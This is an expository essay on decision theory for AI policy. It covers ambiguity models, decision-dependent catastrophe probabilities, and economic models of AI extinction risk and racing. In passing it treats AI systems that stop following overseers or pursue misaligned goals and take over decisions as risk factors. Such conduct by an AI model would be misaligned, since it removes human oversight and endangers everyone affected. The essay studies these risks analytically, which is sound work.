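# Decisions about AI risk when the policy chosen changes the probability of catastrophe

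## Catastrophe probabilities that depend on the policy chosen

Decision theory studies how to choose when the outcomes are uncertain. Statisticians, economists and philosophers developed its standard models in the twentieth century, and governments and firms now use versions of them to weigh the cost of a precaution against the chance of a disaster. They usually estimate how likely the disaster is and then compare the options.

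The probability of a catastrophe from advanced artificial intelligence is hard to estimate before a policy is chosen. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell et al., 2025) gives four examples of what such a catastrophe might be: disruption of critical infrastructure, compromised energy systems, new pathogens and military escalation. The probability of each depends on how fast companies build AI systems, what governments permit, and how competitors respond. A policymaker who asks an expert for the probability of catastrophe is therefore partly asking the expert to predict the policy that the policymaker is trying to choose. If the expert answers in public, the answer may also change the probability.

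### Acts, states and priors

Much of the standard vocabulary comes from *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972, first published in 1954). In Savage's example, a cook making an omelet has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that is still unbroken. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. These options are the acts. The egg is either good or rotten, and each possibility is a state (often "state of nature"), meaning a description of the world that leaves out nothing relevant. An act and a state together determine a consequence. For example, if the cook breaks a rotten egg into the bowl, there is no omelet and the five good eggs are lost. Formally, an act is a function that assigns a consequence to every state. Savage allows the decision-maker to be a corporation or a nation as well as a person, and choosing a whole policy counts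 as one decision.

Two kinds of number complete the model. A utility measures how good a consequence is. A prior is a probability assignment over the states that the decision maker holds before deciding. The expected utility of an act $a$ under a prior $p$ is

$$EU_p(a)=\sum_s p(s)\,u(a(s)),$$

which means: for each state, multiply its probability by the utility of what the act leads to there, then add everything up. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, works this through for a choice between a year on a boat and a year at home. The boat is worth 200 if it turns out seaworthy and 20 if it does not, and home is worth 100 either way. At even odds the boat comes to 110, so an expected utility maximiser goes sailing.

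The formula uses the same $p$ for every act. Savage's theory needs this restriction because, as Thoma explains, it applies only if the decision maker has described the acts and states so that performing an act makes no difference to how likely a state is. The egg example meets this condition, since cracking an egg does not make it rotten.

### When nobody knows which prior is right

A decision-maker also needs a way to choose a prior. In *Ambiguity and the Bayesian Paradigm*, Gilboa and Marinacci (2011) entered the cholesterol and blood pressure of an imaginary 70-year-old smoker into five online calculators and got ten-year risks of heart disease ranging from 25% to 53%. The estimates varied this much even though doctors have many separate cases to learn from. Gilboa and Marinacci doubt that an agreed probability exists at all when there are few past cases, as with global warming or financial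 crises.

Decision theorists use the term "ambiguity" for uncertainty about which probability assignment is right. The classic demonstration is a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. One urn holds 50 black and 50 white balls, and another holds 100 balls, each black or white, in unknown proportion. A player names an urn and a colour and wins a prize if a ball of that colour is drawn. Most people do not care which colour they bet on, but many prefer the known urn for either colour. No single prior can explain that preference. Preferring the known urn for black implies that black has a probability below one half in the unknown urn. Preferring it for white implies the same for white, but the two probabilities must add up to one.

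Two rules for choosing under ambiguity have become standard (*Decision theory and the "almost implies near" phenomenon*, a 2025 paper, picks them as the popular models on which to try out its theorem). The older is maxmin expected utility, from Gilboa and Schmeidler (1989), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. The decision maker keeps a whole set $C$ of priors and values each act by its expected utility under the least favourable one:

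$$V(a)=\min_{p\in C} EU_p(a).$$

The other is the smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*. Here the decision maker attaches a weight $\mu(p)$ to each prior, computes the act's expected utility under each, passes the results through an increasing function $\varphi$, and averages:

$$V(a)=\sum_{p}\mu(p)\,\varphi\big(EU_p(a)\big).$$

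(With infinitely many priors, the sum becomes an integral.) If $\varphi$ is concave, meaning it flattens as utility rises, the rule penalizes acts whose expected utility varies across the priors. If $\varphi$ is linear, the rule reduces to expected utility with the averaged prior.

Both rules reproduce Ellsberg's pattern. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and the player thinks the unknown urn holds either 25 or 75 black balls, with equal weight on each. A bet on the known urn is worth 50. Under maxmin, a bet on either color from the unknown urn is worth 25. Under the smooth model with the square root for $\varphi$, the unknown urn scores the average of $\sqrt{25}$ and $\sqrt{75}$, or about 6.83, and the known urn scores $\sqrt{50}$, or about 7.07. The player avoids the unknown urn under both rules, but much less strongly in the smooth model.

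In the working paper behind the smooth model, Klibanoff and colleagues argue that the set $C$ in maxmin mixes up what the decision maker believes with how much the decision maker dislikes not knowing, since a larger set could reflect either. The smooth model represents the beliefs by $\mu$ and the dislike by $\varphi$, and maxmin over a given set of priors becomes the extreme case of infinite aversion to ambiguity. One of their examples sounds a lot like AI policy: a manager gets different probabilities from different experts and has some view of how credible each expert is. *Model and Predictive Uncertainty* (Denti and Pomatto, 2022) later put the model on other foundations, with special attention to a decision maker who believes that data could eventually reveal the true probabilities. A catastrophe that can happen only once will not supply such data, so ambiguity about it may never go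 away.

### Racing wins in both columns

When the policy chosen changes the probability of catastrophe, we can't treat AI risk as just a hard case of ambiguity. A small example shows what goes wrong if we collect the experts' probabilities of catastrophe and use one of the two rules to compare policies.

A government can either race, by letting its developers build AI as fast as they can, or regulate. The two possible states are "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". Without a catastrophe, racing is worth 100 and regulating is worth 80, because regulation delays some of the benefits. With a catastrophe, racing is worth 5 and regulating is worth 0, because a country that raced enjoyed more of the technology beforehand.

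| Act | No catastrophe | Catastrophe | Expected utility if the risk is 5% | Expected utility if the risk is 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 5 | 95.25 | 71.5 |
| Regulate | 80 | 0 | 76 | 56 |

Racing is better in each state, so it is better under every prior. If the probability of catastrophe is $p$, racing has an expected value of $100-95p$ and regulating has $80-80p$. Racing's advantage is $20-15p$, which is still 5 when catastrophe is certain.

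No degree of ambiguity aversion changes the government's choice here. Suppose the experts disagree, and the government takes both 5% and 30% seriously. Under maxmin, it compares the two acts at their worst and races, because racing scores 71.5 and the other act scores 56. Under the smooth model with equal weights and the square root again, the scores are about 9.11 and 8.10, so it still races. A more sharply curved $\varphi$ would not change this, because racing scores higher at both probabilities and any increasing $\varphi$ preserves that ranking.

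This extends beyond the two rules. Gilboa and Schmeidler's axioms include monotonicity, which requires that an act at least as good as another in every state be at least as good overall. Gilboa and Marinacci call it a basic axiom of rationality, and it is hard to dispute as long as the choice of act doesn't change how likely each state is.

Now suppose the risk of catastrophe is 30% if the government races and 5% if it regulates. Racing is worth $0.70\times100+0.30\times5=71.5$ and regulating is worth $0.95\times80+0.05\times0=76$, so regulating is better. Both values were already in the table, in opposite corners. Anyone who uses a fixed prior compares the acts within one column. This government has to compare racing in one column with regulating in the other, which it can't do by picking a single column, however carefully it picks.

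Regulation is the better choice only if it lowers the probability of catastrophe by enough. With these payoffs and a 5% risk under regulation, regulation comes out ahead only if racing carries a risk above roughly 25%. A government that expected regulation to cut the risk from 20% to 5% should still race, because the expected payoff is 81 from racing and 76 from regulation.

The 5 in the table makes racing score higher than regulation whether or not a catastrophe occurs, but assuming a fixed risk is an error even without it. If a catastrophe after racing is worth −50 instead, a fixed risk of 30% favours regulation, but only by 56 to 55. With a risk of 30% under racing and 5% under regulation, the margin is 76 to 55. The fixed risk happens to lead to the right choice here, but it leaves out nearly all of regulation's advantage.

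### The same mistake about nuclear weapons

The philosopher Richard Jeffrey used an argument about nuclear disarmament in *The Logic of Decision*, which the blog post *Commonplaces and Comments 5* (2011) goes through. A country can arm with nuclear weapons or disarm, and the possible states are war and peace. If disarmament is better in both states, it seems that the country should disarm whatever it thinks the chance of war is. Believers in deterrence would reply that the weapons make war less likely. Jeffrey concluded that the argument needs an extra premise, that war is equally likely whether the country arms or disarms. An advocate of disarmament could defend that premise, for instance by arguing that the weapons increase the risk of accidental war by as much as deterrence reduces the risk of deliberate war, but this is a claim about the world that can't be established from a table of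 outcomes.

Jeffrey's remedy was to weight each consequence by the probability of the state given the act. This replaces $p(s)$ with $p_a(s)$, a separate probability assignment for each act $a$. A probability that changes with the act is called a decision-dependent probability, and the 30% and 5% above are examples.

The words "given the act" could mean that the act brings the state about, or only that the act is a sign of it. Jeffrey's later text *Decision* illustrates this with a hypothesis of the statistician R. A. Fisher, who suggested that a gene might incline people both to smoke and to develop lung cancer. If Fisher had been right, taking up smoking would have been a sign of worse health without causing any harm. Causal decision theorists therefore insist on the probability that the act would produce, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains. The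 distinction matters for AI policy because governments that regulate AI may also be the ones with careful engineers and well-run power grids. A low accident rate among them would then make regulation look more effective than it is. The 30% and 5% in the racing example are meant as the risks that each policy would bring about.

Savage would instead have objected to the table's use of "catastrophe" as a state, because the act influences whether it occurs. Skyrms (1990) agrees that Savage's theory gives the right answers when the acts have no causal influence on the states. Savage had already made a similar move in his omelet example, where a cook does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelet, and the answer becomes part of the state. In the same way, the state could include a response function, a rule that gives a probability of catastrophe for every policy. The lecture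 notes *Causal Decision Theory* add the complaint, which seems fair, that Savage's framework has no good way to express the independence it requires between states and acts, at least if independence is a matter of probability. Savage assigns probabilities to states but not to acts, so the suitability of the states has to be checked outside the theory.

### Why climate policy mostly escapes the problem

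Climate policy also involves a possible global disaster and experts who disagree, yet people who study it use priors and ambiguity rules without running into the trouble above. This is because climate models differ over physical quantities that no tax or treaty can alter, such as climate sensitivity, the warming that eventually follows a doubling of carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Policy changes emissions, which modellers supply as inputs in scenarios ranging from low to high, and they can run every model on every scenario. The uncertain quantity is then like Savage's egg in that the choice doesn't affect it, and the effect of policy enters the calculation separately, through emissions.

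Carpenter and colleagues point to a further advantage of climate risk analysis, which can use defined observables, such as temperatures and sea levels, and known geophysical models that connect them. For AI, nobody can write a complete list of the harms it might cause. Their objection concerns the list of possible outcomes, so it would apply even if policy had no effect on AI risk.

Klibanoff and colleagues illustrate ambiguity with an official whose policy depends on the future climate and who is unsure, among other things, how political agreements on emissions will turn out. Whether politics can count as a state of nature in this example depends on who the official is. An engineer planning a sea wall can treat the world's emissions as given, since the wall will not change them, but a negotiator for a large emitter cannot, because the negotiations could change them.

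Almost everyone who makes an important decision in AI policy is in the negotiator's position. A worldview here means an expert's whole account of AI risk, including how each policy would change the risk. One expert may expect developers to skimp on safety testing when a competitor is close behind, while another expects them to test thoroughly anyway because accidents are expensive. Experts may also disagree about whether governments would enforce a limit on training large models, or whether AI systems will keep following instructions once they are more capable than their overseers. These disagreements are about how developers, governments and AI systems will behave, and policy affects all three. It changes what firms gain by hurrying, what inspectors are allowed to see, and even how developers train AI systems.

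AI risk usually has no counterpart to climate sensitivity, which analysts can estimate before policymakers choose a policy. When two experts put the probability of catastrophe at 5% and 30%, they may disagree about the technology. They may also agree completely about the technology but expect different policies. In that case, an analyst who treats their numbers as rival priors mistakes their predictions about policy for beliefs about the technology.

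### Direct effects, forecasts and rivals

The probability of an AI catastrophe can depend on the decision in three ways, and each requires different evidence.

In the simplest case, the policy alters the risk directly. For example, mandatory testing before release may catch a fault that would otherwise have caused an accident. This effect doesn't depend on anyone reading a forecast or watching a competitor. The decision maker does need to know how large the effect is. In the racing example, a cut in risk from 30% to 5% is large enough to justify regulation, but a cut from 20% to 5% is not.

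Forecasts can also alter behaviour. Suppose a respected institute announces a 30% chance of catastrophe. Developers who believe it may slow down, and the risk might fall to 10%, so the forecast would have helped make itself false. Or governments might conclude that a decisive technology is close and hurry to get it first, which would push the risk above 30%. Some forecasts, called fixed points, are still correct after everyone has reacted to them. A government could prevent these reactions by keeping its forecast secret, but secrecy would not change the effect of a testing rule on faulty systems.

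Rivals also react to what a government or company does and to what they expect it to do next. Regulation might bring the risk down to 5% if foreign developers kept to their present pace. If they sped up to take the lead, the risk under regulation might be 15%. Regulating would then be worth 68, and racing, still worth 71.5, would again be the better choice. Rivals might instead treat the restraint as an opportunity to slow down, and the risk could then drop below 5%. With these payoffs and a 30% risk under racing, regulation is the better choice as long as the risk under it stays below about 10.6%, which may depend entirely on people the government does not control.

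### Deciding against nature and deciding against rivals

When a developer has rivals, its decision is a problem for game theory rather than single-person decision theory. The encyclopedia entry *Decision Theory* describes game theory as the study of interactions among individuals. In a decision against nature, the things the decision maker does not control have no aims. For example, a cook's plan to make an omelet does not affect whether the egg is rotten. A rival developer has aims and takes everyone else's plans into account when making its own.

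A player's best response is the choice that gives them the best outcome given what the others do. In a Nash equilibrium, every player's choice is a best response to the others' choices, so no player could do better by changing only their own choice. An equilibrium need not be good for the players. If each of two developers does better by racing whatever the other does, the only equilibrium is for both to race, even if both would prefer that neither did.

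For any one player, this can look like an ordinary decision. *Analyzing Games with Ambiguous Player Types using the MINthenMAX Decision Model*, a 2016 paper, treats finding a best response as a choice under an unknown state of the world, where the unknown is the opponents' characteristics and actions. This lets a player apply rules like maxmin to an opponent. But to estimate how likely a rival is to race, a government has to work through the rival's own decision, which depends partly on what the rival expects the government to do. Models of an AI race therefore solve for both sides' choices and the probability of catastrophe together.

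## Keeping fixed priors over how the risk responds to policy

The racing example went wrong because the table treated "catastrophe" as a state of nature. A defender of the standard models can reply that the table was just badly drawn, and that the government can redescribe the states so that its policy does not influence them.

One way is to ask what would happen under each policy. Racing would either end in catastrophe or not, and so would regulating, which makes four combinations:

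| Act | Safe either way | Catastrophe only if the government races | Catastrophe only if it regulates | Catastrophe either way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | 100 | 5 | 100 | 5 |
| Regulate | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The government does not know which column describes its world, but nothing it does will change the column. If racing would have ended in catastrophe, that stays true even if the government regulates and avoids one. Racing now does much worse than regulation in one column, so it is no longer the better act under every prior. Suppose the prior gives 70% to the column where both policies are safe, 25% to the one where only racing is dangerous, and 5% to the one where both are. The risk is then 30% under racing and 5% under regulation. The ordinary expected utility formula gives 71.5 for racing and 76 for regulation, the same values Jeffrey's formula gives with separate probabilities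 for each act, but it uses a single fixed prior.

Experts rarely claim that racing would definitely end in catastrophe. They are more likely to give a risk for each policy, so the state of the world can instead be defined as the response function, the rule that connects risk to policy. On this view, policy changes the risk but not the rule. Each worldview corresponds to one response function, and the government holds a fixed prior over the worldviews.

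The smooth model then becomes

$$V(a)=\sum_{\theta}\mu(\theta)\,\varphi\Big(\big(1-r_\theta(a)\big)\,u(a,\text{safe})+r_\theta(a)\,u(a,\text{catastrophe})\Big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for a worldview, and $\mu(\theta)$ is the weight the government gives it. The response function $r_\theta(a)$ is the probability of catastrophe if the government adopts policy $a$ and worldview $\theta$ is right. The two utilities are the payoffs from the table, with and without a catastrophe. The expression inside the large brackets is the policy's expected utility under that worldview. The function $\varphi$ is the same as before. The policy $a$ appears in $r_\theta(a)$ but not in $\mu(\theta)$, so the priors can stay fixed while the risk changes. For maxmin, the government takes the lowest of the bracketed values instead of averaging them.

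### Three worldviews

Suppose the government consults experts with three worldviews. In worldview A, AI is a fairly manageable technology and regulation makes little difference. In worldview B, hurried development is very dangerous and regulation removes most of the danger. In worldview C, regulation hands the lead to careless rivals, so it makes a catastrophe more likely. With the same payoffs as before, the figures are:

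| Worldview | Risk if racing | Risk if regulating | Expected utility of racing | Expected utility of regulating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | 1% | 98.1 | 79.2 |
| B | 60% | 20% | 43 | 64 |
| C | 20% | 35% | 81 | 52 |

With only A and B, weighted equally, regulation is narrowly ahead on the average, 71.6 to 70.6, and clearly ahead under maxmin, 64 to 43. This removes the problem from Section 1. The government can use a fixed prior and still choose to regulate, and its attitude to ambiguity now affects how strongly it prefers regulation.

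When C is added and each worldview gets a third of the weight, racing has the higher average, 74.0 to 65.1. Racing still ranks higher with a logarithm for $\varphi$, 69.9 to 64.1 (converted back into payoff units). Under maxmin, regulation ranks higher, 52 to 43.

If A and B share the rest of the weight equally, about 3.5% on C is enough to reverse the average, because regulation was only one point ahead without C and is 29 points behind under C. Under the logarithmic rule, it takes about 17%. A government that dislikes ambiguity much more could still regulate with equal weights on all three. With $\varphi(x)=-1/x^2$, which bends more sharply than the logarithm, regulation wins by 62.3 to 61.3. The choice of $\varphi$ therefore matters a good deal now, although it did not in the original table.

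The example also shows that the most pessimistic worldview can differ by policy. B gives the highest risk for racing and C gives the highest risk for regulating, so a cautious government can't just follow the most pessimistic expert. Under maxmin, it compares B's risk for racing with C's risk for regulating, although nobody believes both. If it asked each expert for only one probability of catastrophe, it wouldn't learn how the risk depends on policy, since an answer of 20% could be B's figure for regulating or C's figure for racing.

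### Insurance and climate economics

Economists have long used response functions. In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection* (1972), Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker separated spending that makes a loss smaller from spending that makes it less likely, and called the second kind self-protection. A sprinkler limits the damage from a fire, while a burglar alarm reduces the chance of a break-in. The chance of a break-in depends on which alarm a homeowner chooses, but expected utility can handle that choice if the homeowner knows how well each alarm works.

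Berger, Emmerling and Tavoni, in *Managing Catastrophic Climate Risks under Model Uncertainty Aversion*, went further by letting experts disagree about how well the protection works. In their model, a decision maker chooses how far to cut emissions. Each expert has a curve giving the probability of a climate catastrophe for every level of cuts, and the decision maker applies the smooth rule to the curves. This is the formula above, except for the costs of acting now and the discounting of the future.

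Their curves came from a survey in which Kirsten Zickfeld and colleagues asked twelve climate scientists how likely the Atlantic overturning circulation, a current that carries heat northwards, was to collapse at different levels of warming. Of the eleven who answered, three put the probability at 40% or more for warming of 4°C by 2100, and two put it at 90% for 6°C. Three gave a collapse no chance at any temperature. Berger and colleagues weighted the experts equally because they had no basis for ranking them.

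They found that the effect of ambiguity aversion depends on how the experts' disagreement changes with policy. They measured disagreement by the variance of the experts' probabilities at each level of cuts. If experts would all consider the risk fairly low after deep cuts but disagree about the risk after shallow cuts, then deep cuts also reduce the disagreement. Someone averse to ambiguity will then cut emissions further than an expected utility maximiser would. The proof assumes that the aversion does not grow as expected utility rises. The Atlantic survey fitted this pattern, since the scientists disagreed less at lower temperatures.

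In DICE, a widely used model of the climate and the economy, the curves had a moderate effect. With both kinds of aversion set at 1, the possibility of a collapse justified cutting cumulative emissions by about 15% more than in the standard model. Raising the aversion to disagreement between experts to 10 increased this to 19%. Raising ordinary risk aversion to 10 instead increased it to 32%.

The three AI worldviews have the same structure. Estimates of the risk run from 2% to 60% under racing but only from 1% to 35% under regulation, so regulation narrows the disagreement even with C included. This is why racing's lead shrinks from 9.0 points on the average to 5.8 under the logarithmic rule. Aversion to ambiguity favours regulation here, but it has to be quite strong to outweigh C's estimates.

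Climate economics has a case where one side thinks policy has no effect. In slides for a symposium on carbon prices, van der Ploeg (2017) assigned probabilities to a mainstream scientific model and to a sceptics' model in which temperature peaks at 1.3°C above the pre-industrial level whatever governments do. In the scientific model, the peak is 3.4°C under the best policy and 7°C under inaction. Giving the sceptics a 10% chance of being right barely changed the best policy. This is reassuring about the method, but the racing example is much more fragile, partly because its margin is so thin and partly because C believes that regulation does harm, rather than merely having no effect.

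### Models of AI risk with one planner

Several economists have applied this kind of reasoning to AI, usually with a single planner who decides for everyone. Their models differ in whether the planner can reduce the risk in any way other than avoiding the technology, and readers can easily misread the results if they don't know which case a model assumes.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, takes the danger as given. AI raises growth in consumption to 10% a year, at a hazard of 1% a year, where the hazard is the rate at which extinction strikes given that it has not struck yet. The planner chooses only how long to use AI. With growth $g$ and hazard $\delta$, another year is worthwhile as long as

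$$\delta\,v(c)\le g,$$

where $v(c)$ is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. Jones puts this ratio at about 6 in the United States today. It rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and each extra purchase matters less to them, so at some point the planner stops.

The timing of that point depends on risk aversion, which here measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With risk aversion of 1 (logarithmic utility), the planner runs AI for 40 years, raising consumption 55-fold with a total chance of extinction of about one in three. With risk aversion of 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the hazard is 2% a year instead of 1%, the planner never starts, even with logarithmic utility. Jones says both hazards are made up for illustration.

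Using AI for longer raises the total risk in this model, so the model has a response function of sorts, with time as the policy. But the planner has no way to make a year of AI safer, and Jones lists investment in safety among the things left out. In a second version, the planner decides once whether to adopt AI, and the whole risk falls at once. The planner accepts a risk of up to 4.9% if risk aversion is 2, and up to 29% if AI would also halve death rates from other causes. A government could compare these thresholds with an outside estimate of the risk, but they don't help it work out whether regulation would lower that risk.

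Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate similar thresholds for transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than humans. They break the probability of doom into four parts: the chance $p_1$ that such AI arrives, the chance $p_2$ that it then takes over the important decisions, the chance $p_3$ that its goals are misaligned with human flourishing, and the chance $p_4$ that an initially well-aligned system later goes wrong and can't be corrected. The total is

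$$p(\text{doom})=p_1p_2p_3+p_1p_2(1-p_3)p_4.$$

This helps show how much information is lost in a single overall figure. Setting all four probabilities at 50% gives a risk of about 19%, and setting them at 100%, 30%, 30% and 50% gives about 20%, so two experts could hold these views and appear to agree. Yet a policy that guaranteed later correction, making $p_4$ zero, would leave a risk of 12.5% on the first view and 9% on the second.

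Growiec and Prettner take the probabilities as given in most of their calculations, though, and ask how much risk a planner should tolerate for faster growth. In their baseline, risk aversion is 1.5, the planner discounts the future at 3% a year, and AI raises growth to 30% a year. The planner should then accept a one-off extinction risk of at most 0.28%. If only risk aversion changes, the limit is about 45% when it is 1 and about 0.001% when it is 2. At 0.7, the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

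They also consider a mounting risk, where the hazard rises with consumption. The danger then responds to what people do, since faster growth makes each later year more dangerous. If the hazard rises with the logarithm of consumption, the planner in the baseline never builds the technology. Even with a mounting risk, the planner chooses only whether to build it.

The tolerable risk of 0.28% depends heavily on how bad death is compared with being poor. Jones gives death a utility of zero, as do Growiec and Prettner. Jones sets the utility of living so that a year of life is worth six years of consumption, roughly in line with the values US agencies use. Growiec and Prettner also give bare subsistence a utility of zero, and they measure today's consumption in multiples of subsistence. Their published limits follow if today's consumption is about 47,000 times subsistence, which makes a year of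 life worth about 430 years of consumption in their baseline. With Jones's figure of six and the rest of their baseline unchanged, the tolerable risk rises from 0.28% to about 16%, so a disagreement about the value of life can matter as much as any disagreement about AI.

In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) study how quickly the economy should adopt a technology that might turn out to be harmful, when society learns about the danger over time. They found that adoption should be gradual, typically slow at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster productivity growth is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because there is more to lose while the danger is still unclear. They take the chance that the technology is harmful as given. Adoption changes how much society loses if it is, so in Ehrlich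 and Becker's terms this is closer to self-insurance, which reduces the size of a loss, than to self-protection, which reduces its probability.

The planner can finally reduce the risk itself in Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. If society spends $x$ per person, the probability of extinction is

$$\delta(x)=(1-\phi)\,\delta_0+\phi\,\delta_0\,e^{-\alpha N x},$$

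where $\delta_0$ is the risk without any spending, $\phi$ is the share of it that money can remove, $N$ is the population, and $\alpha$ governs how quickly spending works. In the baseline, the risk over the next ten years is 1%, money can remove half of it, and a whole year's GDP would remove half of that half. Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8% of GDP a year for the decade, which would bring the risk down to 0.67%. If money can remove only a fifth of the risk, the best figure is 5.9%.

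Nobody knows these parameters, so Jones drew ten million random combinations. The initial risk ranged from 0% to 2%, and the share of it that spending could remove ranged from 0% to 100%. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was zero in 33% of the draws.

Of the AI models here, this comes nearest to a fixed prior over response functions, but Jones finds the best budget for each draw separately, as if the planner knew which draw was true, and then averages the budgets. A government has to set one budget without knowing. It can't spend nothing in the third of cases where spending is useless and a great deal in the others. Under the formula above, it would choose the single budget with the highest utility averaged over all the draws, which does not in general equal the average of the ideal budgets. That calculation is no harder than the one Jones did, so the problem is in how the approach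 was applied rather than in the approach itself.

### Too many states and too few observations

The number of states doubles with each added policy, and soon no government could form a sensible prior over all of them. Two policies made four columns in the table above, and ten would make 1,024. Ten yes-or-no rules can be combined into 1,024 policies, and the number of columns would then have 309 digits.

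The government need not decide how often the same world would be dangerous under both policies, because expected utility depends only on the total risk under each. In the example with risks of 30% and 5%, the two acts would still be worth 71.5 and 76 if the prior were 66.5% for safety under both policies, 28.5% for catastrophe only under racing, 3.5% for catastrophe only under regulation and 1.5% for catastrophe under both. A short formula can also cover a whole range of policies. Jones describes the risk at every level of spending with three parameters, and Berger and colleagues fitted each scientist's answers with two.

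Jones's formula only allows the risk to fall or stay the same as spending rises. It therefore rules out in advance the possibility that safety policy could backfire, and none of the ten million draws resembles worldview C. A short list of worldviews can easily include C, but it may leave out another possibility.

Carpenter and colleagues sort possible AI catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined but not yet seen, and those that nobody has imagined, and they think the last group is large. An expert can still estimate the total risk at 20% without listing what might go wrong, but it is much harder to say how a testing rule would change the probability of an accident that nobody has thought to test for. Carpenter and colleagues propose that some teams write detailed scenarios, including what might have prevented the harm, and that insurance underwriters separately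 estimate the probabilities and losses, over many rounds. This would give experts more to base a response function on, though some catastrophes would remain unimagined.

A shortage of data may be the more serious difficulty. The government can try only one policy at a time, and the rest of each response function describes what would have happened under other policies. Suppose the government starts with equal weights on A, B and C, regulates, and sees no catastrophe. By Bayes' rule, the weights become about 41% on A, 33% on B and 27% on C. A, the worldview in which regulation was hardly needed, gains the most. Nothing has tested B's claim that racing would have carried a 60% risk. After a few such rounds, the government might conclude that it can safely race without having learned anything about racing.

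A defender can answer that the worldviews also predict events short of catastrophe. If C is right, foreign developers should pull ahead soon after the rules take effect. If B is right, inspectors should keep finding serious faults in systems that developers were ready to release. Such evidence could help estimate how much policy would change the odds, although each piece supports a worldview only as strongly as it is connected to catastrophe. Where there is no evidence, the estimate depends entirely on the prior. Jones's uniform distribution from 0 to 1 for the share of the risk that money can remove reflects this lack of evidence. The answer then depends directly on the choice of distribution, so the government should at least check whether its decision would change under another one.

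### Rivals inside the response function

Fixed priors are hardest to justify when the response function includes other people's decisions. Berger and colleagues had good reason to treat an expert's curve as a state of nature, because the ocean's behavior does not depend on what governments are planning. C's 35%, by contrast, depends on rivals who are trying to guess the government's next move.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) models two players choosing when to deploy artificial general intelligence, where a catastrophe would hurt both equally no matter who caused it. When a player compares deploying first with letting the other go first, the harm from a catastrophe counts equally against both options and cancels out. A worse catastrophe therefore does not make either player wait, although a single planner would hold back. An analyst who estimated the risk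 from how a planner ought to behave would misjudge how it responds to policy.

Tan also finds that the players would stop rushing if they faced enough liability for unsafe deployment, or if the winner had to share enough of the prize. So C's figure can't apply to regulation in general. It might be right for a government that restrains only its own developers, but much too high for one that also offers its rivals a share of the benefits.

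The government can still list such policies separately, work out how rivals would respond to each, and enter the resulting risk as $r_\theta(a)$. Worldviews would then differ about what rivals want and know. The analyst solves the game beforehand, so the government faces an ordinary decision. This seems adequate for a country or company whose rivals react predictably.

The redefinition works less well when a policy could lead to more than one equilibrium. Suppose that after the government regulates, each rival would slow down if it expected the others to, and speed up if it didn't. With the same technology and rivals, the risk might be 5% if they all slow down and 35% if they all speed up. The government could treat the rivals' expectations as another unknown state and put a prior on them. But it can influence those expectations through what it announces and how firmly it seems to mean it,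 and the redefinition was supposed to remove states that the government can influence. It could add every possible announcement to the list of policies, though this would require more states. Or it could give up the fixed prior and let the set of probabilities it guards against change with the decision.

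## Letting the set of probabilities change with the decision

A fixed prior is hard to keep when a government's own announcements affect whether its rivals slow down or speed up. The government can instead assign probabilities to each of its acts from the start, so it doesn't need to find an underlying state that its policy leaves unchanged. It would then allow for a risk of catastrophe of either 5% or 35% if it only regulates, and perhaps just 5% if it also makes a commitment that persuades every rival to slow down.

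### Probabilities given the act

Jeffrey built a whole decision theory this way. An option is a proposition that the decision maker can make true, such as "we regulate AI". "There is a catastrophe" is a proposition as well, so acts and events appear in the same ranking, and people can prefer a sunny day tomorrow to a rainy one without being able to choose either. The value of a proposition, which Jeffrey calls its desirability, is the expected utility given that the proposition is true:

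$$\operatorname{des}(A)=E(u\mid A).$$

This theory doesn't require events to be independent of acts, which Joyce counts as a significant advantage over Savage's theory. Another advantage is that its underlying theorem, which the mathematician Ethan Bolker proved, doesn't need "constant acts", which have the same consequence in every state. Savage's decision maker has to rank such acts even when they make no sense, like a policy that leaves a country equally prosperous whether or not an AI catastrophe has destroyed it.

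### The archer who can aim to miss

Jeffrey takes the conditional probabilities as part of what the decision maker believes. Drèze (1987), in *Espérance morale avec risque moral*, asked how people would choose if they could influence the events they bet on. An Olympic archer might be indifferent between betting 100 dollars on winning, on losing, and on a coin landing heads. But the archer might aim to miss if losing paid 100,000 dollars, so the chance of winning depends on the prize. Economists call this moral hazard, a term from insurance. Someone who has insured a house for more than its value has a reason to be careless with fire.

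Now let a coin decide whether the 100,000 dollars goes with winning or with losing. An archer who always tries to win doesn't care whether the toss comes before or after the contest. One who is willing to miss wants the toss first, to know where to aim. The standard axioms require the timing to make no difference. Drèze assumed only that nobody would strictly prefer the later toss, and proved from this and the other usual axioms that the decision maker values an act by

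$$V(a)=\max_{p\in \Pi}\sum_s p(s)\,u(a(s)),$$

where $\Pi$ is a closed, convex set of probability assignments.

This is the maxmin formula with a maximum in place of the minimum. In maxmin, the set contains the probabilities that the decision maker can't rule out, whereas Drèze's set contains those the decision maker can bring about. A developer that could hold its own risk anywhere between 5% and 30%, and would lose from a catastrophe, should therefore use 5%, while a cautious government that knew only that the risk lay in that range should use 30%.

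The theorem does not apply when people care about their efforts as well as the results, which excludes most AI developers because safety testing is expensive for them. Drèze also excludes games of strategy, where a later toss can be better. Tax authorities, for example, choose which returns to audit after everyone has filed. An AI regulator who audited a random sample of safety reports would probably also choose the sample after the reports were submitted, since a developer that knew it would not be audited would have little reason to be thorough.

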